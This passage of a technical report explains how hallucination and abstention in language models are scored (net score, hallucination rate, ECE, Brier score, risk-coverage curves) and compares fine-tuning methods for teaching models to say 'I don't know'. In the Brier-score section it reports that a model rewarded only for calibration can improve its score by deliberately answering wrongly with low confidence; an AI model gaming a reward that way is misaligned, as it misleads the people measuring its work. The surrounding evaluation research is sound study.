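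Scores from a system card do not belong in the same ranking as scores from Artificial Analysis. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, a net score of 43, while Mythos 5 scored slightly above 57 in Anthropic's test. Anthropic used only the public questions and three grades instead of four. Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5 with its safeguards on, which pass some questions to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

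Public questions can also end up in training data and inflate scores. The comparison Artificial Analysis published with v1.1 shows no general sign of this. Across 86 models, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. That average could still hide an inflated score for an individual model.

### Grading hedges and partial answers

All of these figures depend on a person or a model deciding what counts as an answer. Jackson and colleagues illustrate their four grades with a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. They grade "24.8", the reference answer, as correct; "25" as partially correct, because it is accurate but not detailed enough; and "28.0" as incorrect. They grade the reply "I'm not certain of the exact value without checking a reliable source or table" as not attempted.

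Their grading model receives the question, the reference answer, the response, and written rules with examples, and returns a single letter. Under these rules, a response that admits ignorance counts as not attempted, even if it then offers a guess. In the example, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and the response says it does not know, then suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the response gets no credit. The hedged answers that Yona and colleagues recommend would often get no credit either, even when the guess is useful to the reader.

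How hedged guesses are counted can greatly affect the hallucination rate. Suppose a model gives 50 right answers, 20 wrong ones, 20 plain abstentions and 10 hedged guesses, of which 4 are right and 6 wrong.

| Rule for hedged guesses | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as abstentions | 50 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 40% |
| Grade the guess | 54 | 26 | 20 | 28 | 57% |

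The net score barely changes, because the right and wrong guesses nearly cancel out. The hallucination rate rises by 17 percentage points, although the model's responses are the same. Training a model to put "I'm not sure, but" in front of its guesses could therefore appear to cut hallucination sharply under the first rule and have no effect under the second.

Partial answers have a similar effect. In AA-Omniscience they add 0 to the net score, just as abstentions do, and they lower the hallucination rate because they count in its denominator but not its numerator. They still belong in the model's coverage, because it did attempt the question. Anthropic's three grades don't include one for partial answers, so "25" for the heating value of coke would have to count as right, wrong or an abstention.

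The grading prompt does not always separate the grades consistently. It requires numbers to match the reference answer to its last significant figure, but one of its examples accepts 1.75 metres for a height of 1.73. It accepts "100.2 million" for a reference of 100 million, yet grades "28.1 million" as only partial for a reference of 28 million because the answer gives too much detail. Software versions must match exactly, so "1.5" is incorrect for version 1.5.0. A model that habitually rounds or adds a decimal place could gain or lose points for reasons unrelated to its knowledge.

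The abstention grade includes refusals, empty responses and requests for more context or tools, so a safety refusal would count the same as an honest "I don't know".

People can check a grading model by labelling a sample of responses themselves. Jackson and colleagues compared four models with manual grading and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed best with the human grades, though they do not give the rate of agreement. Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna instead. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three judges in another test, which grades reports and presentations, to reduce bias towards models from a judge's own family. A single judge is easier to justify for AA-Omniscience because it only has to compare a short answer with a reference.

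Even with a reliable judge, a strong model's hallucination rate is somewhat uncertain, because so few of its responses are not graded correct. If the judge graded 2 of every hundred Fable 5.2 responses as partially correct instead of wrong, the net score would rise from 67 to 69, and the hallucination rate would fall from 57% to 48%. Human checks are therefore most useful on hedged, partial and wrong responses, where a disputed grade changes the rate most.

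## Measuring calibration when some questions go unanswered

The rates in the previous section don't use a model's confidence, so they cannot show whether that confidence is a good basis for declining to answer. Suppose a developer makes a model answer 1,000 questions and records its confidence in each answer. For simplicity, assume the model has only three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Questions | Right | Share right |
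|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| 0.6 | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 200 | 60 | 30% |

The model is calibrated at 0.9 and 0.3, where its confidence matches the share of questions it gets right. It is overconfident at 0.6, since it gets only half of the questions at that confidence level right.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, measures the gap in each bin and weights it by the bin's share of the answers:

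ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. In the example it is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.03. Real confidence scores take many values, so the evaluator has to choose the bins. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the result depends on how many bins there are, and they use a smoothed version instead.

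The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it needs no bins. At a confidence of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and the score over all 1,000 answers is 0.165.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. For the 300 questions where the model reported 0.6, the average score is 0.26, but it would have been 0.25 if the model had reported 0.5.

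ECE can improve while the Brier score gets worse. If the model gave every answer a confidence of 0.66, which is its overall accuracy, its ECE would fall to 0 but its Brier score would rise to 0.224.

A model rewarded only for calibration can also improve its Brier score by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting low confidence, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. If the model in the example replaced its 300 answers at 0.6 confidence with deliberately wrong answers at zero confidence, its Brier score would improve from 0.165 to 0.087. Its accuracy would fall from 66% to 51%, so the Brier score should be reported with accuracy.

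### Scoring only the attempts

Now suppose the developer lets the model decline questions and sets a confidence threshold of 0.7. The model answers the 500 questions on which its confidence is 0.9 and declines the rest. The declined questions have no answers to score, and the answered ones are a sample selected for high confidence.

The simplest remedy is to score only the attempts. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) measures ECE this way, recalculating it at each threshold. In the example, coverage is 50%, attempted accuracy is 90% and the ECE is 0. If the developer lowers the threshold so that the model also answers questions at 0.6 confidence, coverage rises to 80%, attempted accuracy falls to 75% and the ECE becomes (300/800) × 0.1 = 0.0375. The ECE changes even though the model's knowledge and confidence stay the same.

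An ECE of 0 on the attempted questions is useful to someone who reads only those answers, if future questions resemble the test questions and the threshold stays the same. But ECE on attempted questions is a poor way to compare models with different coverage, since a model can reach 0 by declining every question on which its confidence is wrong.

Selective answering can even make an overconfident model look underconfident. Suppose the model has a confidence of 0.6 on each of the 300 questions but answers only 150, declining the rest because of some other feature of the questions. If it gets 100 of the 150 right, its 67% accuracy makes it look underconfident, although its accuracy on all 300 is only 50%.

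### Forced answers

Forced answers provide the missing data on declined questions. In the example, the model gets 210 of the 500 declined questions right when forced to answer, so its needless abstention rate is 210/660, or 32%.

Those 210 needless abstentions do not by themselves make the threshold wrong. A threshold of 0.7 corresponds to a penalty of 2.33 points for each wrong answer, so answering all 500 questions would have gained 210 points and lost about 677. With a threshold of 0.4, the penalty would be 0.67, and the model should have answered the questions where its confidence was 0.6, for a gain of 50 points.

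Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, used forced answers to measure how many right answers a cautious prompt loses. Eleven models first answered 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions with no option to decline. Under the cautious prompt, each model then listed the facts it needed, rated its confidence in each one and declined if the average was below 0.9. The models declined about 100 questions on average, and Şenol classed 69% of these as "lost value" and 31% as correct abstentions. Consistent with that split, right answers fell by about 67 and wrong answers by about 34. The prompt is therefore worth using only if a wrong answer does about twice as much harm as a right one does good.

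This method assumes that the forced answer is the one the model would have given. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, when GPT-4o was allowed to decline, its most probable answer other than declining matched its forced answer 82% of the time. Its confidence in the answers also shifted more on questions it declined than on questions it answered, so forced answers may be least reliable on the declined questions, where the evaluator needs them.

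Some abstentions already contain a forced answer. Wen and colleagues call a reply such as "I can't answer, but I suppose it might be 1912" a partial abstention. An evaluator can count the question as unanswered when measuring coverage and still use the guess to test calibration.

Unanswerable questions, such as the one about the museum's Sunday hours, are useful for testing whether the model declines, but forcing the model to answer them reveals little.

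### Scoring the decision to decline

An evaluator can instead grade the model's decision to answer or decline, counting it as good if the model answers correctly or declines a question it would get wrong. Wu and colleagues call the share of good decisions abstention accuracy and measure it with a threshold of 0.5. The evaluator still needs forced answers for answerable questions, but can mark declining as correct on unanswerable ones. The model does not have to report a confidence.

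In the example, a threshold of 0.7 produces 450 right answers and 290 good abstentions, or 74% good decisions. If the model also answers at 0.6, it produces 600 right answers and 140 good abstentions, which is again 74%. Both policies get the same score because a needless abstention and a wrong answer lower it equally, and the model gets exactly half of the questions at 0.6 right.

Subtracting a penalty of L points for each wrong answer distinguishes the two policies. At L = 3, the policy with 50% coverage scores 450 − 150 = 300 points, and the policy with 80% coverage scores 600 − 600 = 0. The developer has to know the penalty to use this measure, and the result applies only to that penalty.

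### Behavioural calibration

Testing one model at many stated thresholds removes the need to choose a single penalty or obtain a confidence figure. OpenAI's 2025 paper uses the term "behavioural calibration" for the desired behaviour, which is that for any threshold t stated in the prompt, the model answers when its chance of being right is above t and declines when it is below. The paper suggests checking this by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds.

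Wu and colleagues turn the idea into two tests. At every threshold t, the model should get at least a share t of the questions it attempts right. When forced to answer the questions it declined, it should get less than a share t of them right. If the model in the example follows its own confidence exactly, it produces these results.

| Stated threshold | Questions answered | Attempted accuracy | Declined questions it would get right |
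|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 66% | none declined |
| 0.55 | 800 | 75% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 500 | 90% | 42% |
| 0.95 | 0 | none answered | 66% |

The model passes both tests at all four thresholds, even though it is overconfident at 0.6. At a threshold of 0.55, it answers 300 questions that it has only a 50% chance of getting right, but the 500 easier questions keep its average accuracy well above 55%.

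Comparing neighbouring thresholds shows that the model is miscalibrated. When the threshold rises from 0.55 to 0.65, the model stops answering 300 questions. When forced to answer them, it gets 150 (50%) right, while a calibrated model would get between 55% and 65% right.

Models can be either overconfident or too cautious about answering. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment with stated penalties, all four models had negative scores at the stated thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, which means their accuracy on the questions they attempted was below those thresholds, so they were overconfident. In Kumaran and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o was too cautious. According to the fitted formula, when it was 80% confident, it was as likely to answer as to decline at a stated threshold of about 46%. When it was 60% confident, that threshold was about 10%.

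A model can also respond to the target and still miss it. The trained 4-billion-parameter model in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* declined about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49% at a target of 0.9, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of 90%. If these averages came from a single test, the model would have correctly answered about 46% of the additional questions it declined at the higher target.

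This kind of test is valid only if the model can interpret the instruction correctly. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 rewordings and chose one under which Gemma declined every question at a threshold of 100%. A poor result may therefore reflect the wording of the prompt as much as the model's confidence.

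Testing at every threshold leads back to the Brier score. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and declining earns t, and the evaluator averages the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A right answer given with confidence p earns 1 point at every threshold below p, and the model collects t at every threshold above it. A wrong answer earns only the credit for declining. Over all questions, the average score is

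½ × (1 + accuracy − Brier score).

In the example this is ½ × (1 + 0.66 − 0.165) = 0.7475. Wu and colleagues derive the same result on a different scale, and Tan and colleagues show that giving some thresholds more weight than others also produces a proper scoring rule. The Brier score therefore weights every threshold equally, which may not suit a developer who needs only one. For a hospital tool with a threshold of 0.88, the model's behavior at 0.2 hardly matters.

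### The risk-coverage curve

A developer who has not yet chosen a confidence threshold can compare all of them on a risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk (the share of attempted answers that are wrong) against coverage. The evaluator ranks the answers by the model's confidence, then calculates both values for the most confident answer, the top two, and so on up to all 1,000. The example gives these points.

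| Lowest confidence answered | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 34% | 34% |

The error rate stays at 10% up to half coverage, then climbs to 25% and finally to 34% when the model answers every question. It is flat at first because the model gives the first 500 questions the same confidence, so the confidence scores can't be used to pick out the easier ones.

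The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes the usual calculation for N questions, in which coverage rises in steps of 1/N and no two questions have the same confidence. Some questions in the example do have the same confidence, and the evaluator can handle these ties by averaging the area over random orderings of the tied questions. The area in the example is about 0.166, which is close to the Brier score only by coincidence.

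The area depends on the range of coverage it includes. In the example, the average risk is 0.10 up to 50% coverage and 0.166 over the whole curve. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), which tried to reproduce an earlier result, found that the original had not stated its range. Some of the published figures suggested that the area stopped at 73.7% coverage, but the best possible score should then have been about 0.01, and the original gave 0.068. The reproduction reported its main comparison with and without this cutoff, which narrowed the differences but did not reverse them.

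AURC also gives heavy weight to errors made with high confidence. If the model's surest answer is wrong, selective risk is 100% when it answers one question, 50% when it answers two and 33% when it answers three. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show that AURC is a weighted error rate in which each error has the weight

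−ln(1 − G),

where G is the share of questions on which the model is no more confident. The weights average 1. An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6. With 1,000 questions, an error on the surest answer counts about 7,500 times as much as one on the least sure answer.

Confident errors should count for more, since a higher threshold does not remove them. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that AURC gives them so much weight that improving the answers or their ranking can sometimes make the score worse. They trace this to selective risk, which divides by the number of attempts and so ignores declined questions.

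To correct this, Traub and colleagues plot wrong answers as a share of all questions, as in the last column of the table. The area under this curve is the average share of questions answered wrongly across all levels of coverage, which is 0.104 in the example. Each error now counts in proportion to the number of coverage levels at which the model gives that answer. With 1,000 answers, an error on the most confident one counts 1,000 times as much as an error on the least confident. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six datasets, the new measure substantially changed the rankings on five of them. They still recommend selective risk at a fixed threshold, where it measures how likely an answer the user receives is to be wrong.

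Another correction subtracts the area of a perfect ranking, in which the model declines all of its wrong answers before any right one. At 66% accuracy, the perfect curve has an area of about 0.066, leaving an excess of about 0.100. The subtraction is meant to isolate the quality of the ranking from accuracy, but Traub and colleagues cite research showing that it does not fully do so.

A developer with a firm limit on errors can ignore the area. *Knowing When to Answer* (2026) reports the highest coverage a model can reach with risk at or below 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%. In the example, the model reaches 50% coverage at a risk of 10%. It reaches about 67% at a risk of 20% by also answering 167 randomly chosen questions at 0.6. It cannot reliably meet a 5% limit if it answers anything, because even its surest group is wrong 10% of the time.

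These coverage figures depend on the developer finding the right threshold in advance. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tests this with target calibration error, the average gap between target risk and actual risk. The developer sets a threshold for each of a range of target risks, then measures the actual risk on separate questions. If a threshold meant to give 10% risk gives 13% on those questions, the gap for that target is 0.03.

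### Calibration and ranking ability

The risk-coverage curve uses only the order of the confidence scores, so it cannot show whether they are calibrated. If the model reported 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 instead of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the curve would be the same, but the ECE would rise from 0.03 to about 0.32. With a threshold of 0.7, the model would then answer every question.

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than random ranking, and 1 is perfect. The example has 660 right and 340 wrong answers, which make 224,400 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 151,500 of them and the same confidence in 53,400, so the AUROC is 0.79. The model that reports 0.66 for every answer has perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.5.

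Traub and colleagues' corrected area combines this ranking ability with accuracy. If A is accuracy with every question answered, the area is

A(1 − A)(1 − AUROC) + ½(1 − A)².

A model can therefore improve it by ranking its answers better or by getting more of them right. With A = 0.66 and an AUROC of 0.79, the formula gives the 0.104 found above.

Two models can rank their answers about equally well and still differ widely in calibration. In Wu and colleagues' tests of 2025 models on 100 very hard maths problems, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked their answers with AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.70, but GPT-5's smoothed calibration error was 0.16 and Gemini's was 0.43. Gemini got 54% of the problems right, so its calibration error was close to its 46% error rate, as expected of a model that is almost always nearly certain.

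Such a model can look well calibrated when its task gets easier. Wu and colleagues also asked Gemini for its confidence in individual claims within its solutions, and 89% of those claims were right. Its calibration error fell to 0.13, but its AUROC stayed about the same, at 0.72.

Calibration is usually easier to repair than discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A developer who knows that answers given with 0.98 confidence are right half the time can relabel their confidence as 0.5, but this doesn't separate the right answers in that group from the wrong ones.

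### Poorly served classes and small samples

An average over all attempts can hide poor performance on one group of questions. Suppose the 1,000 questions ask which of five hospital departments should handle a patient's message, and 200 of the messages are emergencies. With a threshold of 0.7, the model answers 500 of the questions, all at a confidence of 0.9.

| True department | Messages | Answered | Right | Wrongly sent to emergency |
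|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 200 | 40 | 10 | n/a |
| Other | 800 | 460 | 440 | 20 |

Attempted accuracy is still 90% and the ECE on the attempts is still 0. But class-conditional accuracy, the share of attempted questions from one true class that the model gets right, is only 10/40, or 25%, for emergencies. For the other departments together it is 96%.

A nurse who reads the answer "emergency" does not know the true class, and so needs a different figure, which is how often that answer is right. This is its prediction-conditional accuracy. The model answered "emergency" 30 times and was right 10 times, so the accuracy for that answer is 33%, despite a stated confidence of 90%. The accuracy for all other answers is 94%. Prediction-conditional accuracy depends on the mix of messages, because if more of them were emergencies, the answer "emergency" would be right more often. The SDM estimator,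 described in a later section, takes both kinds of accuracy into account.

Coverage can differ between classes too. The model answers only 20% of the emergencies but 58% of the other messages, and a single coverage figure of 50% would not show this difference. Declining an emergency may be safer if a person then reads the message quickly.

Dividing the results this way leaves few answers in some groups, which makes their accuracy estimates less precise. With 450 right out of 500, a 95% confidence interval for attempted accuracy runs from about 87% to 92%. With 45 right out of 50, it runs from about 79% to 96%. For the 30 "emergency" answers, it runs from about 19% to 51%. *Explicit Abstention Knobs* advises against interpreting selective risk when a model has answered fewer than 50 questions, as often happens at high thresholds.

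Small samples also inflate ECE, because chance gaps in either direction count as error. If a perfectly calibrated model answered 50 questions at a confidence of 0.9, its measured ECE would average about 0.03, nearly as large as the real error of 0.0375 in the example. Estimates of AURC are also generally biased in small samples, though Zhou and colleagues prove that they approach the true value as the sample grows.

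### Sources of confidence

All of these measures need a confidence score, which a developer can get in several ways. The most direct is token probability, the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. On a multiple-choice question, the developer can read the probability of each option. On an open question, the model may divide its probability between "1912", "in 1912" and "It was 1912", so the probability of any one wording can understate its confidence in the date. Some providers do not reveal these probabilities.

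Token probabilities often need adjusting. Kumaran and colleagues divided GPT-4o's raw scores for the options by 4.1 before turning them into probabilities. They chose 4.1 to minimise ECE on 1,000 separate questions. This adjustment, called temperature scaling, made the model's confidence much less extreme and gave an ECE of 0.046. With the adjusted probabilities, the AUROC was 0.90 for GPT-4o but only 0.62 for Gemma 3 27B, so token probabilities can work well for one model and poorly for another.

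A developer can also ask the model how confident it is, which works even when the provider hides token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues showed each of four models its own earlier answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-level scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the two were only weakly correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. Each helped predict which questions a model would decline, even after the researchers had accounted for the other. Stated confidence therefore seems to add some information about whether a model will decline, but it is not reliable enough to be the only test of whether an answer is right.

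Stated confidence also tends to cluster at high values. In Şenol's experiment, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 reduced average coverage only from 94.5% to 93.7%, and raising it to 0.9 reduced coverage to 87.6%. Şenol therefore treats the threshold as a setting to tune by experiment rather than as a probability.

A developer can measure confidence by agreement among samples, without token probabilities or a confidence figure stated by the model. The developer asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's output, and counts how often the answers match. If seven of ten answers name the same year, the confidence is 0.7. In the simplest version, used by Kalai and colleagues, the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree, which gives only a yes or a no. More samples give a finer scale but take more computation. For open questions, a person or a program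 also has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, and Kalai and colleagues used the model itself for this.

Agreement between samples measures consistency, so it does not detect errors that the model repeats. If the model has learned a common misconception, it may give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten. In the example, some of the 50 wrong answers at 0.9 could be repeated errors of this kind, and drawing more samples would not reveal them.

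To choose between these sources, a developer can collect forced answers to one set of questions and compare each source's AUROC, calibration and risk-coverage curve on those answers. The developer then needs to test the best source on the kind of question users will ask, because calibration may not carry over from one kind to another. Wu and colleagues took one confidence score from a critic, a network that learns during training to predict whether the model's answer will be right. After training on maths, the critic's smoothed calibration error was 0.06 on the hard maths problems and 0.67 on SimpleQA's factual questions, of which the model answered only 3% correctly.

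## Fine-tuning on "I don't know", and why it overshoots

The usual way to teach a model to abstain is to find out which questions it gets wrong and train it to decline them. A developer starts with a large set of questions that have known answers, and then takes four steps:

1. Ask the model every question.
2. Sort the questions by whether it answers correctly.
3. Keep the correct answer as the training target for questions it got right, and use "I don't know" as the target for questions it got wrong.
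4. Fine-tune the model on both groups.

This recipe fits the labels to the model, which is necessary because the unknown questions differ from model to model. For retrieval-augmented models, *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) sorts questions by whether the model and documents together can supply the answer.

The recipe's weak point is how it sorts questions, because a single right or wrong answer is a rough measure of what a model knows, and the result may no longer hold by the end of training.

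### R-Tuning

The recipe goes back to *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), which tested it on three early open models. The main version keeps the correct answer to every question and adds "I am sure" if the model had got the question right or "I am unsure" if it had not, so the trained model always answers and then labels its answer as sure or unsure. A variant, R-Tuning-R, replaces the answer to each question the model had got wrong with one of 16 phrases such as "It is not known". Later studies mostly use "R-Tuning" for this replacement method.

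The largest model, LLaMA-13B, gave these results on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions such as which country a politician is a citizen of. The shares for R-Tuning-R follow from its published figures of 44% coverage and 87% accuracy on the questions it attempted.

| LLaMA-13B on ParaRel | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 42% | 58% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on all the correct answers | 67% | 33% | 0% |
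| R-Tuning-R | 38% | 6% | 56% |

Compared with the original model, R-Tuning-R gives 53 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and only 3 fewer right ones. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it gives about 28 fewer of each, so the two score about the same at a penalty of L = 1. Ordinary fine-tuning evidently enabled the model to correctly answer many questions of a kind it used to get wrong, while R-Tuning-R trained it to decline questions of that kind. Some of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning may come from learning the answer format rather than from better recall.

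R-Tuning-R did worst where the model's initial accuracy was low. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, LLaMA-7B started at 27% accuracy, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. After R-Tuning-R, it answered fewer than 10% of the questions and got fewer than half of those right, or about 4 correct answers per hundred questions asked.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the main version on three sets of unanswerable questions, such as why mice can catch cats. LLaMA-13B declined 96% to 98% of them, compared with 2% to 12% after ordinary fine-tuning. Because none of the questions were answerable, a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

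Their better evidence concerns calibration. In another variant, they asked the model each training question ten times and labelled the half with the least consistent answers "unsure". On ParaRel, the resulting LLaMA-13B had an expected calibration error of 0.06, compared with 0.23 for an ordinarily fine-tuned model whose confidence they measured by agreement among ten answers.

### Conflicting and outdated labels

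Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, give two reasons why the recipe causes needless abstention.

One reason is that similar questions get opposite labels. Asked which city Chicago O'Hare International Airport is in, a model correctly answers "Chicago". It gives the same answer for Chicago Rockford International Airport, which is in Rockford. The recipe therefore trains the model to answer the O'Hare question and decline the Rockford one, although the two produce nearly the same internal activity. Zhu and colleagues found many such pairs, with cosine similarities above 0.97. Training on these conflicting labels may lead the model to decline both questions. The model probably learns "I don't know" more easily, because every declined example reinforces the same few words while the correct answers all differ.

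The other reason is that labels go out of date during training. A model might at first answer that one Scottish league team has a name ending in "United", when the answer is three. Fine-tuning on other questions can correct this, but the "I don't know" label stays, so the model learns to abstain on a question it could now answer correctly. To see how common this is, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B only on MMLU questions it already answered correctly and confidently. The probability of the right option rose for 69% of the questions where it had started below 0.5. A rise does not always make the answer right, so 69% is an upper limit on the share of outdated labels in this test.

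Their method, CRaFT, addresses each problem. To reduce conflicts between similar questions, it considers how certain the model is as well as whether it is right. It keeps the right answers the model is most certain of and replaces the wrong answers the model is least certain of with "I don't know". It drops confident errors, such as "Chicago" for Rockford's airport, from the training data. This removes the conflict, but the model is then not trained to decline the questions it gets confidently wrong.

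To avoid outdated labels, CRaFT starts with a rehearsal, a short round of fine-tuning on questions the model already knows well. The developer then retests the model and discards any "I don't know" example on which the model has improved. The final training run starts from the original model.

The table shows each remedy's effect on Llama 3 8B. TriviaQA is a set of open trivia questions. The declined shares are what remains after subtracting the shares of right and wrong answers from 100%.

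| Training | MMLU: right | Wrong | Declined | TriviaQA: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0.1% | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% |
| Standard recipe | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% |
| Certainty filter only | 57.5% | 15.3% | 27.2% | 49.1% | 18.0% | 32.9% |
| Rehearsal filter only | 62.1% | 18.4% | 19.5% | 43.0% | 11.2% | 45.8% |
| Both (CRaFT) | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% |

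CRaFT usually made the models decline more often, although Zhu and colleagues present it as a way to reduce needless abstention. Across two models and four test sets, it gave both fewer right and fewer wrong answers than the standard recipe in seven of the eight comparisons. The certainty filter on its own came closer to the stated aim. In all four comparisons on open questions, it gave more right answers than the standard recipe, but also more wrong ones.

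CRaFT's advantage is in a score that rearranges to

right − wrong × (right before training ÷ wrong before training).

This is a net score whose penalty for wrong answers depends on how good the model was initially. A model that declined questions at random would score 0, so a positive score means the abstentions were better than random. On MMLU, where the penalty is about 2, CRaFT raised the score from 20.4 to 34.0. At a penalty of 1, the score rose only from 42.3 to 43.7. On TriviaQA at that penalty, the untrained model scored 33.6 and CRaFT 32.6, so training helps there only if a wrong answer does slightly more harm than a right one does good.

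Needless abstention accounts for only some of the lost right answers. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on ordinary TriviaQA answers, with no "I don't know" examples, also lowered its share of right answers, from 66.8% to 55.0%.

### Leaving out borderline questions

The recipe mislabels a question when the model guesses the right answer by luck, or when it knows the answer but gives it in a form that the grader rejects. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) shows that these errors are concentrated among questions the model half knows, and that leaving those questions out improves training.

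They first had the model answer 10,000 TriviaQA questions. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether its answer will be right. The probe draws a flat boundary between known and unknown questions, and the distance of a question from that boundary is

d = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖,

where x is the internal activity and w and b are the numbers the probe learned. Among the questions closest to the boundary, the probe did little better than chance, with an AUROC below 0.6. An and colleagues therefore kept only the 25% of the remaining questions that lay farthest from it. They trained the model to answer those on the known side and to decline those on the unknown side.

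They score the result with a reliability figure from 0 to 100, which is high only if the model answers known questions and declines unknown ones. On TriviaQA, their method raised the score from 74.4 with the standard recipe to 77.1 for Llama 3 8B, and from 75.0 to 77.6 for Qwen3-8B. Training Qwen on questions at a middle distance gave 74.6, and training it on the nearest gave 73.2. Clearer examples therefore helped even with the same amount of data.

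Discarding too much data does harm, however. Keeping only the farthest 6.25% of questions reduced Qwen's reliability to 68.1. A developer can get most of the benefit without a probe by asking the model each question ten times and keeping only those it always gets right or always gets wrong. This simpler filter reached a reliability of 76.2.

Like CRaFT's certainty filter, this approach trains the model on clear cases and relies on it to generalize to borderline ones. How the model should treat a question it has a 60% chance of getting right depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, so this approach cannot settle it.

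### Training with a rejection token

All of these methods attach one label to a whole question. SEAL, a method from Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, works on tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces one at a time. It adds a rejection token to the vocabulary. Whenever the model's favourite next token during training is not the correct one, part of the target shifts from the correct token to the rejection token. The shifted share is

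α = τ × (1 − p_correct / p_top),

where p_correct is the probability the model gives the correct token, p_top is the probability of its favourite, and τ is a cap that Huang and colleagues set at 0.5. If the correct token has a probability of 0.1 and the favourite 0.4, then α = 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375. The model then learns to give the correct token 62.5% of the probability and the rejection token 37.5%. A further term in the training objective penalizes it for favouring rejection where its prediction was correct.

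Since α depends on the model's current probabilities, the target changes as the model learns. Once the correct token becomes the most probable, α falls to 0. SEAL therefore avoids the outdated labels that CRaFT's rehearsal is meant to catch.

In the main experiments with SEAL, the model always gave an answer. It explored eight candidate wordings at once and avoided those with a high probability of rejection. For Llama 3 8B, this raised accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning from 64.1% to 66.5% on TriviaQA and from 32.3% to 39.0% on PopQA, another set of factual questions. Without the extra search, the figures were 65.6% and 36.3%, so part of the gain comes from more computation when answering.

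The rejection token can also trigger an abstention. In another test, Huang and colleagues let the model produce the token and replaced the reply with a refusal whenever it did. They report that this beat R-Tuning at both answering known questions and declining unknown ones. Developers still face the trade-off, because raising τ from 0.5 to 0.8 made the model decline more unknown questions but answer fewer known ones.

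Token-level training suits long answers, where a model may know some of the facts and not others. Another approach is to edit the training data. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of removing claims that the base model does not know from ordinary instruction data. The strictest method, Recall Rewrite, asks the base model five questions about each claim and keeps the claim only if the model recalls it consistently. If too little of a response remains, a second model replaces it with a refusal.

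They fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on each version of the data and asked it for biographies of 500 people.

| Training data | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 4 | 5,061 | 36% |
| Low-probability claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | 45% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56% |

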